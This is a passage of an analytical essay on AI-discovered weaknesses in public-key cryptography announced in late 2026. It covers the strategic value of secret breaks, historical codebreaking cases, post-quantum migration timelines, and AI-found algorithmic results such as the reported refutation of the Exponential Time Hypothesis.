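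The attack may be too expensive for nearly everyone to run, or too slow today but improving quickly. Either is more plausible than an attack that is faster only for enormous keys, which would fit the phrase "no immediate threat" but give two companies little reason to rush their own migrations. A cheap attack on ordinary keys would explain the rush, but it is also less plausible because it would make the companies' reassurance false.

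This reasoning depends on the statements being candid. The people who wrote them had agreed with the government on what to disclose, and VandeHei describes a shared concern to warn the public without causing panic. They may have chosen the mildest accurate wording. For example, "the public" might not include a foreign ministry or a central bank. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the companies' statement as strongly suggesting that no cryptographic collapse is imminent. That is reasonable for the near future, but the statement gives no estimate of when a practical attack might arrive.

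### The sceptical reading

Sceptics have a good case that much of the December warning was old advice. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026) quotes the security executive Keenan Skelly, who said that nobody had broken RSA, that the NSA had already specified the same algorithms for national security systems, and that only the timetable was new. The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings* notes that the move to quantum-resistant encryption has been under way since about 2016. NSA's *News & Highlights* page shows that the agency announced new post-quantum measures on 1 October 2026, two months before the warning, citing the threat from quantum computers. All new national security purchases had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, so a reminder in early December would have been normal.

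People have also read too much into such advice before. In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would prepare for post-quantum cryptography. It advised partners that had not yet adopted Suite B, a list of algorithms that relied heavily on elliptic curves, not to spend much on adopting it. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) called this advice puzzling and unexpected, and many people wondered whether the agency knew of a secret weakness in elliptic curves. None came to light in the following decade. Worry about quantum computers, which threaten both RSA and elliptic curves, would have been reason enough for the advice.

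In 2026, however, the government announced a discovery, so outsiders did not have to infer one from the advice. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) had treated the NSA's warning as one about quantum computing. That was a fair reading on 4 December, but the companies' statement the next day made it untenable. The sceptics are still right that nobody has shown the public a break of RSA or of elliptic curves. Only the companies that found the weaknesses and the government that received their reports have described them, and nobody else can check how serious they are without the methods.

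### What nobody outside knows

The public does not know which mathematical problem is weaker than experts believed, or whether there is more than one. Nobody has released an estimate of how many operations an attack would need, how much money it would cost, or which key sizes it would work against. The companies have not said whether their researchers ran an attack on small keys, as Anthropic did with HAWK, or have only a proof or a calculation.

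Outsiders also do not know who else has the result. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. Other researchers reported results similar to the HAWK and AES attacks within days, which is a reason to doubt that two American companies will remain the only ones that know about these weaknesses.

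Bitcoin uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to authorise payments, and some of its oldest wallets expose their public keys. A thief who could break that curve with little computation could empty those wallets, so payments from them might be a sign of such an attack. On 3 December, hours after the government's warning, four wallets that had been inactive for nearly 17 years each moved 50 bitcoins, worth about $2 million, to newer and more secure types of address. The most likely explanation is that an owner was taking precautions, but the public record of payments cannot confirm this, because a signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like the owner's.

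## What a secret break is worth to its holder, and for how long

Someone who could break elliptic-curve cryptography in practice could empty old bitcoin wallets, but a government would probably have better uses for the method, such as decrypting recorded messages or forging the digital signatures of a bank, a ministry or a software company. These uses differ in how many private keys the holder must compute and in what other people might notice.

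### What a break allows

Reading recorded traffic needs no contact with the victim. When a browser connects to a website, the two usually agree on a key through an elliptic-curve version of the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Anyone along the route can record the two public values and the encrypted data. An eavesdropper who has a break can compute one of the secret numbers from the matching public value, derive the shared key and decrypt the recording, perhaps years later. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that upgrading both ends of a connection next year will not remove the copies other people have made of today's traffic.

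Modern systems create fresh secrets for each connection, so each recording usually takes a separate computation to decrypt. If one computation cost $10,000, decrypting a million connections would cost $10 billion, but a foreign service would pay $10,000 for an ambassador's call. Some methods can reuse work across keys. For discrete logarithms modulo a prime, the number field sieve needs one very long calculation per prime, after which each logarithm takes little computation. In 2015 researchers estimated that a state could afford the long calculation for a 1,024-bit prime. Many systems used the same few primes, and breaking one of them would have exposed about two-thirds of the VPN servers the researchers scanned.

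To impersonate a website, an attacker has to forge signatures. A site proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate, which a certificate authority has signed. Anyone who computes the site's key can pose as that site, and anyone who computes the authority's key can make certificates for every site (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*). The impostor must also get between the victim and the real site, for instance by controlling part of the network, and can then read passwords and alter pages.

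A forged software update gives an attacker more access than decrypting messages does, because it installs the attacker's program on the victim's machine, where it can read messages before they are encrypted. According to Quantum Computing Report, Cloudflare considers data leaks severe but broken authentication catastrophic, since attackers with forged credentials can get in through remote logins.

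Bitcoin is a simpler target, because a valid signature is enough to move the money and nobody can reverse the payment. Many addresses show only a hash of the public key until the owner spends from them. A thief would then have about ten minutes to compute the private key before the network records the owner's payment. The oldest wallets show the public key itself, so the thief could take months.

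| Use | Key the holder must compute | What others could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading recorded traffic | Usually one per connection | Nothing |
| Impersonating a server | The site's or a certificate authority's | A diverted connection, or an unfamiliar certificate |
| Forging a software update | The software maker's | The forged file, if anyone keeps a copy |
| Taking cryptocurrency | The wallet's | A public payment |

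If each key were expensive to break, the holder would do best to target signing keys that stay in use for years and unlock many systems. Browser makers appear to be defending those keys first. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), on 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Garrett notes that Chrome will still accept P-256 keys from individual sites.

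High costs would also protect most people, because they would not be worth attacking with an expensive method. Lefkowitz (2026) argues in *Don't Panic!* that the December findings should be of little or no concern to the general public. That is sound advice for individuals, but the companies and ministries that hold their data may still be worth attacking.

### Why a holder might leave the worst uses alone

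A government that reads a rival's messages can lose access as soon as the rival becomes suspicious. In May 1927 British ministers read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government then moved its diplomatic traffic to one-time pads, and Britain's codebreakers could no longer read it.

The British were more careful during the Second World War. When decrypted Enigma messages revealed a convoy's position, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane over it before attacking, so that the enemy would blame the plane. In June 1941 the Admiralty used decrypts to hunt German supply ships but chose to spare two, because the loss of every ship would look suspicious. Royal Navy ships then came across those two by chance, and Germany lost them as well. Germany investigated the losses and concluded that Enigma was still secure.

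A forged update leaves more evidence than an intercepted message. In 2012 researchers found Flame, an espionage program that had spread partly by posing as an update from Microsoft. Its makers had forged Microsoft's signature with an unpublished variant of a known attack on the MD5 hash function. Within days, Microsoft withdrew trust from the certificates involved. Cryptographers reconstructed much of the attack from the forged certificate.

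A rough calculation shows when restraint pays. Suppose silent reading is worth v per month and the holder expects it to last another T months. A conspicuous use that has probability p of exposing the break is worthwhile only if it gains more than

p × v × T

If v is 10, T is 36 months and exposure is certain, the gain has to exceed 360. If T is 3 months, it has to exceed only 30. A holder therefore has the least reason to hold back when rivals are close to finding the method or victims are about to finish migrating. A hurried migration leaves fewer targets, but it may encourage the holder to attack the remaining ones openly.

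Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, expects that China, if it found a break first, would use it for intelligence and counterintelligence, and perhaps as leverage. He thinks China would almost certainly not "melt the internet", because that would not serve its interests. He worries more that it might quietly break into the American AI companies to steal their models.

Criminals have no intelligence collection to protect, so they have less reason to wait, but even they might not profit much from an obvious theft of bitcoin. The price fell dramatically after the December announcement, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), although nobody had shown that a theft had occurred. A proven theft would presumably push the price down further, reducing the thief's profit unless they had bet on the fall.

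### Enigma

Rejewski's work on Enigma is the best-documented case of a mathematical result that one side kept secret and used for years. A German operator chose three letters as the setting for a message and encrypted them twice in a row, starting from a setting that all operators shared that day. The first and fourth letters of the result therefore came from the same original letter. With enough messages from one day, Rejewski could list which fourth letter went with each first letter.

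A six-letter alphabet is enough to show the idea. At each position, Enigma swaps letters in pairs. Suppose it swaps a–b, c–d and e–f at the first position, and a–c, b–e and d–f at the fourth. If a message begins with a, the operator typed b, so the fourth letter is e. In the same way, e leads to d, and d leads back to a. The letters a, e and d form a loop of three, and b, c and f form another.

The machine's plugboard also swapped pairs of letters, using cables that could be connected in about 100 billion ways. But the plugboard in effect only renames the letters. Exchanging a and c everywhere in the example changes which letters are in each loop but still gives two loops of three. Rejewski could therefore ignore the plugboard and search the 105,456 possible rotor settings for those that gave the right loop lengths. The Polish team spent more than a year compiling a catalogue, and could then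 find a day's rotor settings in about 20 minutes.

To compile it, they needed to know how the rotors were wired. Rejewski worked that out in December 1932 by writing the wiring as an unknown permutation in a set of equations. He also had two months of German key lists, which French intelligence had bought from a spy. The theorem about loop lengths was standard algebra that any German mathematician could have looked up.

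Routine upgrades to Enigma came closer to ending the codebreakers' advantage than any discovery of their secret. In December 1938 Germany added two rotors to the set that operators chose from, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60 and overwhelmed the Polish team's resources. Poland shared its methods with France and Britain in July 1939. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using a fourth rotor, and the British could not read their messages for ten months. The secret became widely known only in the 1970s, nearly three decades after the war.

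### Discoveries that the public made later

At GCHQ, James Ellis described the idea of public-key encryption in an internal report in 1970. Clifford Cocks devised an equivalent of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a key exchange like Diffie and Hellman's in 1974. Outsiders reached the same ideas without any leak. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, thought of agreeing on a secret over a public channel in 1974, Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, and RSA followed in 1977. GCHQ gained little from its lead because it did not put the invention to wide use.

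Differential cryptanalysis gave its holders a longer and more useful lead. The attacker compares the encryptions of two inputs that differ in a chosen way. For example, 0110 and 0011 differ in the second and fourth bits. Combining each with the secret key 1010, as in the one-time pad, gives 1100 and 1001, which differ in the same bits, so the attacker can track the difference through this step without knowing the key. The tables inside a cipher turn some differences into others more often than chance would, and over many pairs this bias reveals parts of the key.

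IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, while working on the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). They chose its tables to resist the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept their reasons secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and presented it publicly in 1990. It was highly effective against several other ciphers but much less so against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the history in 1994 and explained that publishing the design criteria would have revealed the technique and weakened the United States' lead in cryptography.

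| Result | Known in secret | Public discovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Public key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

These gaps probably understate how long secrets last, because nobody can list those still hidden. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. He asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies reported in 2026. If it did, those reports may have ended a lead that had lasted for years.

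Spies can end the holder's lead sooner. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed most of the ciphers that the United States had been reading, probably because William Weisband, a linguist working with the American codebreakers, had warned it. An AI company has to protect its model as well as its notes on an attack, because a thief could use the model to look for other attacks.

### Several laboratories with similar models

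A discoverer's lead should shrink as more groups search for the same result. If each rival had the same chance of success every month and would take two years on average, a single rival would leave the discoverer an average lead of two years. With four independent rivals, the first would succeed after six months on average. Real laboratories are not independent, because they train their models in similar ways on much of the same literature. Once one model can solve a problem, the others may soon be able to solve it too.

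The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the near-matches to the HAWK and AES attacks, suggest that the holder of a secret break would have only a short lead. None of these cases shows how long a determined holder could keep a break secret, but in each, more than one group was working at the frontier at the same time.

An anonymous source quoted by Geo News mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects open Chinese models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz himself guesses closer to 12 months. A delay in general ability is only a rough guide to when others will find the same break, because someone still has to choose the problem, which the public warnings have made easier, and pay for the search.

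Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI work on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to Geo News. The pause makes it less likely that another American laboratory will find the same weaknesses, but it does not slow foreign laboratories. If one of those is close to finding them, the United States may lose its lead because of the pause and still not be the only country that knows the weaknesses.

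If rivals are actively looking for the same discovery, an AI that finds it first may give its holder a lead of months, compared with years in the earlier cases. But even a short lead over rival codebreakers can be long enough to do great damage, because the victims take much longer to replace their cryptography.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for deciding when to prepare for quantum computers, and it works for any kind of break. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the current scheme. Some data are at risk if

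x + y > z

This is because the last message under the old scheme will be sent y years from now and must stay secret for another x years. If the break comes within those x + y years, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still needs to be secret.

If diplomatic cables must stay secret for 25 years and migration takes four, the last cables sent under the old encryption must stay secret until 29 years from now, long after a break that arrives in ten. Even migrating overnight would not solve the problem, because cables that an adversary recorded in the past 15 years would still be sensitive when the break arrived.

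A web session may need protection for much less time. Suppose a bank's login token expires after an hour and the bank can change its key exchange within a year. Together these periods are barely more than a year, so a break in ten years would come too late to matter. If the break came in six months, attackers could target new sessions for the remaining six months of the migration. If a session contains a medical record, though, the patient may want that record to stay private for life.

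Secret breaks make the test harder to apply, because z depends on the attacker. Suppose the public will learn of a break in ten years, but an intelligence agency will have it in four. Anyone who plans around the public date will overestimate z for that agency by six years, which is the agency's exclusivity period. If an attacker already has a break, z is zero for that attacker, and every recording that is still sensitive is at risk.

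For website signatures, x is close to zero, since forging one is pointless after everybody has stopped accepting the old key. The test then becomes y > z, and y lasts until the slowest device has changed. Valsorda (2026) writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable "anchors" (keys that a device trusts without further proof) remain. A new, stronger key does not protect a phone that still accepts certificates under the old one.

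### How far migration has come

Web traffic has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. More than half of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare used it by the end of October 2025, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). Cloudflare (2026) put the share above 65% in April, and GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) put it at 73% by December. Growth has slowed, possibly because the remaining connections are harder to upgrade.

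That percentage counts only connections between people's browsers and Cloudflare, which often has to fetch the page from the website's own server. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* tracks those servers separately. A request can therefore count as protected even if Cloudflare's connection to the website's server still uses only an elliptic curve.

Signatures are much further behind. GeekRadar notes that the connections in the 73% still rely on older certificates to prove the website's identity. Size is one obstacle, since the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a P-256 signature. A planned replacement, Merkle tree certificates, lets an authority sign a batch of certificates at once. Each site then needs only a short chain of hashes to show that its certificate is in the batch. For about a million certificates, the chain has 20 hashes of 32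 bytes, or 640 bytes.

Organisations have set very different deadlines:

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New US national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| End of March 2027 | Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue its new certificates |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems |
| End of 2027 | Cloudflare plans to be fully post-quantum |
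| 2029 | Google's target, set before the December warnings |
| 2030 | US federal agencies must finish |
| 1 January 2031 | British organisations should finish their most important migration work |

Cloudflare (2026) had aimed for 2029 until the day after the government's warning. According to Otto, an executive order earlier in the year brought the federal deadline forward from 2035. The January rule applies to new purchases, so equipment agencies already own can keep using older algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will finish their critical systems before the rest.

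Deadlines like these often slip. Hurst notes that US agencies had until December 2009 to sign their entries in the internet's address system, but NIST can still find unsigned federal domains 17 years later. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use.

Some of the changes due in early 2027 are only stopgaps. About one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority that uses P-256, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). Nearly all of these certificates will expire before Chrome's deadline, and their replacements can come from authorities that use RSA or the larger curve P-384, neither of which would withstand a large quantum computer.

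Hardware is harder to change. Garrett's example is the security chips that store a computer's identity keys. Most of those more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. He estimates that physically extracting a key from such a chip costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the chip may still be safer than a stronger key on a disk. Some devices in factories and hospitals cannot change at all. For these, Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* describes a workaround that sends their traffic through quantum-safe tunnels. This protects data in transit but does not stop a device from accepting a forged update.

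Blockchains have a different problem, because no company can order an upgrade. Bitcoin's users would have to agree on a new signature scheme, and owners would have to move their coins to new addresses, which people who have lost their keys cannot do. Users would then have to choose between freezing those coins and leaving them for whoever first breaks the old scheme.

### Hybrids and replaceable designs

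A hybrid key exchange combines two methods. In the version most browsers use, the elliptic-curve method X25519 and the lattice scheme ML-KEM each produce a shared secret, and the browser and server combine the two secrets into one key. An eavesdropper needs both secrets. If one method had a 10% chance of being broken over some period and the other had a 5% chance, the chance of both being broken would be 0.5%, assuming the breaks were independent. The real chance may be higher when the same AI system can search for attacks on both.

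Valsorda reports that the NSA's December guidance allows this hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM, although the agency had previously recommended against hybrids. X25519 uses a 256-bit curve, so if he is right that such curves are now weak, ML-KEM provides most of the protection. The hybrid would still be far better than X25519 alone, but it would no longer have a strong backup against an unexpected attack on lattices. A designer could provide one by adding a scheme based on error-correcting codes.

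Hybrid signatures require more care. If a device requires two valid signatures, a forger has to break both schemes. If it accepts either one, so that older equipment keeps working, the forger only has to break the weaker scheme. Migrations often pass through a stage when new signatures are available but devices still accept old ones.

Designing a system so that its algorithms can be replaced reduces y in Mosca's inequality, the time needed to migrate, whatever the next attack turns out to be. Hurst suggests that buyers ask a supplier to demonstrate how to change the algorithm that checks a device's firmware. If the supplier would have to replace the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. The instruction to change algorithms also needs protection, since an attacker who can forge it can install a weak algorithm. Hash-based signatures are a cautious choice for protecting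 it, because they do not depend on factoring, elliptic curves or lattices.

### A decisive advantage or a large intelligence gain

The strongest argument that a break could be decisive is that it would let its holder forge signatures. A state that could compute software makers' keys with little computing power might enter the computers of a rival's ministries, power companies and weapons suppliers within weeks. It could leave programs there that kept working after the victims had replaced all their keys. A lead of a few months would then give it years of access, which it could use all at once at the start of a war. It might also steal a rival's best AI models, as Mowshowitz fears, and with them the means of finding the next break.

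Enigma is the best evidence for the more modest view. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Britain's codebreaking centre and later wrote the official history of wartime intelligence, estimated that breaking German ciphers shortened the war by at least two years. Yet Poland could read Enigma for most of the 1930s and still fell within weeks in 1939, because it lacked the forces to use what it knew. The Allies also survived ten months when they could not read U-boat messages. A modern state would face similar limits. Many military networks use symmetric keys delivered in advance, and a break would not disable a rival's missiles. Spies already steal a great deal by hacking computers without breaking ciphers, so some of what a break revealed would not be new to them.

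A secret break is more likely to produce a large intelligence gain than a decisive advantage, particularly if each key takes a lot of computation to recover. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, takes a similar view of the December warnings. Soghoian summarises Joyce's view as treating migration as a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. A decisive advantage would probably require an attack on signatures that takes little computation, a target that had barely begun to replace its signing keys, and enough time to break in before anyone caught a forged update. Migration has progressed least for signatures, so the second condition currently holds almost everywhere.

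## Faster algorithms for optimisation and simulation

A faster algorithm for scheduling deliveries or simulating airflow lets its holder do ordinary work with less computation. Unlike a secret break, which gives access to other people's data, it benefits the holder without needing a victim. The effect is like having extra hardware: if a company's programs need half as many steps as a rival's, its 1,000 machines do the work of 2,000 of the rival's. The company gets this capacity on the day it installs the software, without buying chips or finding more electricity.

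A rival can offset a 20% speed-up by buying a fifth more machines, but nobody can buy a thousand times as many to offset a thousandfold speed-up. A faster algorithm is therefore strategically decisive only if the speed-up is very large at the problem sizes people work with and rivals cannot copy it.

### Exponents, constants and problem size

A sorting program that compares every pair of records takes about n² steps to sort n records, while a better one takes about n log₂ n. For a million records, that is a trillion steps against 20 million, so the simple program would need about 50,000 times as many machines to finish as quickly. For ten records, it is 100 steps against 33, and the simple program may still be faster because each of its steps takes less time.

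The constant factor includes the time each step takes. If an old method takes n³ steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n², the new one is slower for every problem smaller than n = 1,000. When the exponents are close together, the new method may be faster only on problems too large to occur in practice. A method that takes 1,000 × n^1.99 steps is faster than one that takes n² steps only when n exceeds 10^300.

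Faster hardware helps little when each added item doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more items in the same time, whereas an algorithm that halves the exponent can handle double the original number.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Two results from October 2026 improve exponents that had not changed for decades. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the sorted list −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 8, if −7 is one of the three, the other two must add up to 7. The search starts with the smallest and largest remaining numbers, −3 and 8. Their sum is 5, which is too small, so the next larger number, 1, replaces −3. Now 1 + 8 is too large, so 5 replaces 8. Then 1 + 5 is too small, so 2 replaces 1, and 2 + 5 works. For a list of n numbers, each choice of fixed number takes at most about n moves, so the whole search takes about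 n² steps.

The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook method tries each point as a stopover for every pair, which takes about n³ steps for n points. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers. Many computer scientists believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers them to 2.9995 for APSP and 1.9992 for 3SUM.

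| Size n | 3SUM steps saved | Shortest-path steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| A million | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| A trillion | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| About 10^376 | 50% | 35% |
| About 10^602 | 67% | 50% |

These savings leave out constant factors. Without those factors, a machine performing 2^60 steps a second would need about ten days to solve 3SUM for a trillion numbers, and the new exponent would save about five hours. In practice it would save nothing, because the constants are, according to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, "enormous".

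Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm, which the two authors then simplified and strengthened. The problem can be pictured as taking N people, D clubs and a list of pairs of people, and counting the clubs that each listed pair shares. Checking one pair takes about D steps. Fast matrix multiplication can count the shared clubs for all N² pairs in little more than N² steps, but most of those counts are unwanted. The new algorithm follows a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips every branch that leads only to unwanted counts. If the list has at most N²/√D pairs, this takes about N²/D^0.063 steps.

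With these numbers, the theorem requires N to be at least D^18. For 16 clubs, that means at least 5 × 10^21 people.

Researchers had already shown how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into this kind of problem. They did so to argue that it was hard, but the translations also mean that a faster way to solve it gives faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. The same speedup extends to other problems, including choosing the most valuable items that fit in a knapsack and comparing the folded shapes of RNA molecules. It does not extend to problems that researchers had only shown to be at least as hard as 3SUM, such as deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line.

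Even a much lower exponent for shortest paths would do little to speed up route planning. Road networks are sparse, since a junction usually joins only three or four roads, so searching from each of the n junctions separately already takes only about n² log n steps.

The results are more useful for judging how far to trust a hardness assumption. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, includes a two-year-old draft on why people believed the 3SUM conjecture. It gives little evidence beyond the fact that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method. According to the draft, 3SUM unfortunately lacks a theorem like the one for NP-complete problems, where a fast method for one would solve thousands of others. Factoring also lacks such a theorem, and its reputation for hardness likewise rests on failed attempts.

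### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later the same month, a larger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which a computer has to set n on/off switches to satisfy a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. One rule might demand that switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off or switch 9 is on. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. The best method before then took about 1.31^n steps, which is still exponential. The ETH states that for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps.

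On 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false. Its model had found an algorithm that counts all the settings obeying the rules in roughly

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant that the paper does not state. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below δn however small δ is. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the strong version of the hypothesis, which implies the ordinary one, is false as well.

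Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of the paper's two methods with a small example of three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five settings satisfy both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, one cannot find this total by counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying.

The method adds an adjustable number, T. Wherever the second rule refers to switch 2, it now uses a mixture of switch 3, with weight T, and switch 2, with weight 1 − T. At T = 0, the puzzle is unchanged. At T = 1, the second rule refers only to switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. One part has three solutions and the other has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. Between these values, the count is a formula in T, which here is the straight line 5 − 2T. Knowing the line's height at T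 = 1, which is 3, and its slope, −2, is enough to follow it back to T = 0 and get the answer, 5. For large puzzles, the line becomes a complicated curve, and most of the work goes into finding enough heights and slopes at places where the puzzle nearly splits.

The size at which this beats trying every setting depends on C. Dias and Lima calculated that the general bound helps only beyond about 10^32 switches if C = 2, and only beyond 10^126 if C = 3. They also worked out the constants in the proof of the paper's sharper method, which is for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch. The bound it guarantees beats trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Szeider found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm tries every setting when there are fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules.

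Anthropic's algorithm has the same general running time and becomes useful at smaller problem sizes, but these are still far too large to be practical. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that, with improvements, it would overtake the best existing methods at about 2^420 rules when there are as many rules as switches, down from 2^33858. For general 3-SAT, the estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) switches. Majdoddin also proved, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's could outperform existing methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches. Improving the constants will therefore not make this approach practical, and a useful version would need a different idea.

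Practical programs for 3-SAT use conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses the settings of some switches, follows the consequences until it reaches a contradiction, and adds a new rule that prevents the same mistake. It can take exponential time on the worst puzzles, but it often solves industrial ones with millions of switches because those have a lot of regularity. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the ETH algorithm will ever beat clause learning.

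The refutation matters more to theorists. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger, usually to show that no algorithm can solve a problem much faster than the known ones. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves slightly weaker versions of many of those results using a hypothesis from 1990, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this hypothesis. For example, it still rules out finding a tour through every point of a flat map with n points in 2^(n^0.49) steps, where ETH had ruled out anything much below 2^(√n).

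*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several problems that do get new algorithms, including finding the fewest points that touch every link in a network. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) adds the problem of turning a network into separate, fully connected groups by changing as few links as possible. Problems whose solution must be a connected network do not obviously benefit, because the natural way to write them as 3-SAT needs about n log n switches, and the extra log n factor more than cancels the saving. The refutation also led to the slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that CIRG mentioned.

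OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the unique games conjecture, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The conjecture mostly implies limits on what algorithms can do. For example, suppose a planner wants to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known fast method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. Fortnow adds that none of the October results brings an answer to P versus NP any closer.

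Another result on his list is a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) in about n^2.25 steps, where the previous record was about n^2.37. At n = 10,000, that is about a third as many steps, ignoring constant factors. A practical version would be valuable because most of the arithmetic in training an AI model is matrix multiplication. But programmers never used the previous record methods because their constant factors were too large, and a lower exponent alone is no reason to expect smaller ones.

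### Savings that companies have measured

Systems that searched for faster programs for problems of ordinary size have had smaller but more useful successes. The textbook way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice handles 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treated the search for such schemes as a game, found one with 47, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor found more practical schemes when DeepMind rewarded speed on particular chips. These multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual methods on those chips.

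DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on whole programs. A language model proposes changes, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One result was a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to DeepMind, the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

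AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures suggest that the routine took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that.

Google's lead in methods was short. Mathematicians in Austria beat one of AlphaTensor's records within days, and programmers released open-source imitations of AlphaEvolve within weeks of its announcement. Later in 2025, outside mathematicians found a simpler version of AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result. Their version multiplies 4-by-4 tables of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications. Google's gain from the 0.7% saving in its data centres could last longer, since few companies have enough computers for such a saving to be worth as much.

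### Can savings in AI training compound?

Cheaper training could start a loop, because a company could spend what it saved on a better model, which might then find further savings. If each round makes training 1% more efficient, ten rounds improve efficiency by about 10%. If each round adds 20%, ten rounds multiply efficiency by about 6.2, which would be a large lead over a rival that started with the same hardware and made no efficiency gains.

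The result changes if easy improvements run out. Suppose the first round gives 20%, the next 10%, the next 5%, with each gain half the one before. The total improvement then never reaches 50%, however many rounds follow. Better models would have to find new savings fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. AlphaEvolve's 1% shows that a model can contribute to its successor's training, but one gain of that size is weak evidence about whether the loop accelerates. New training methods also need large experiments before anyone can rely on them, so a company that finds ideas faster may still have to wait for computing time to test them.

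Outside codebreaking, faster algorithms are most likely to produce a decisive advantage when they are used to train AI models, because each gain makes further gains easier. A company may also be able to hide its gain, since outsiders can see that a model is better but not how much computation went into it. But researchers move between companies and take broad ideas with them. Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and its rivals built their products on it.

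### A practical method for NP-complete problems

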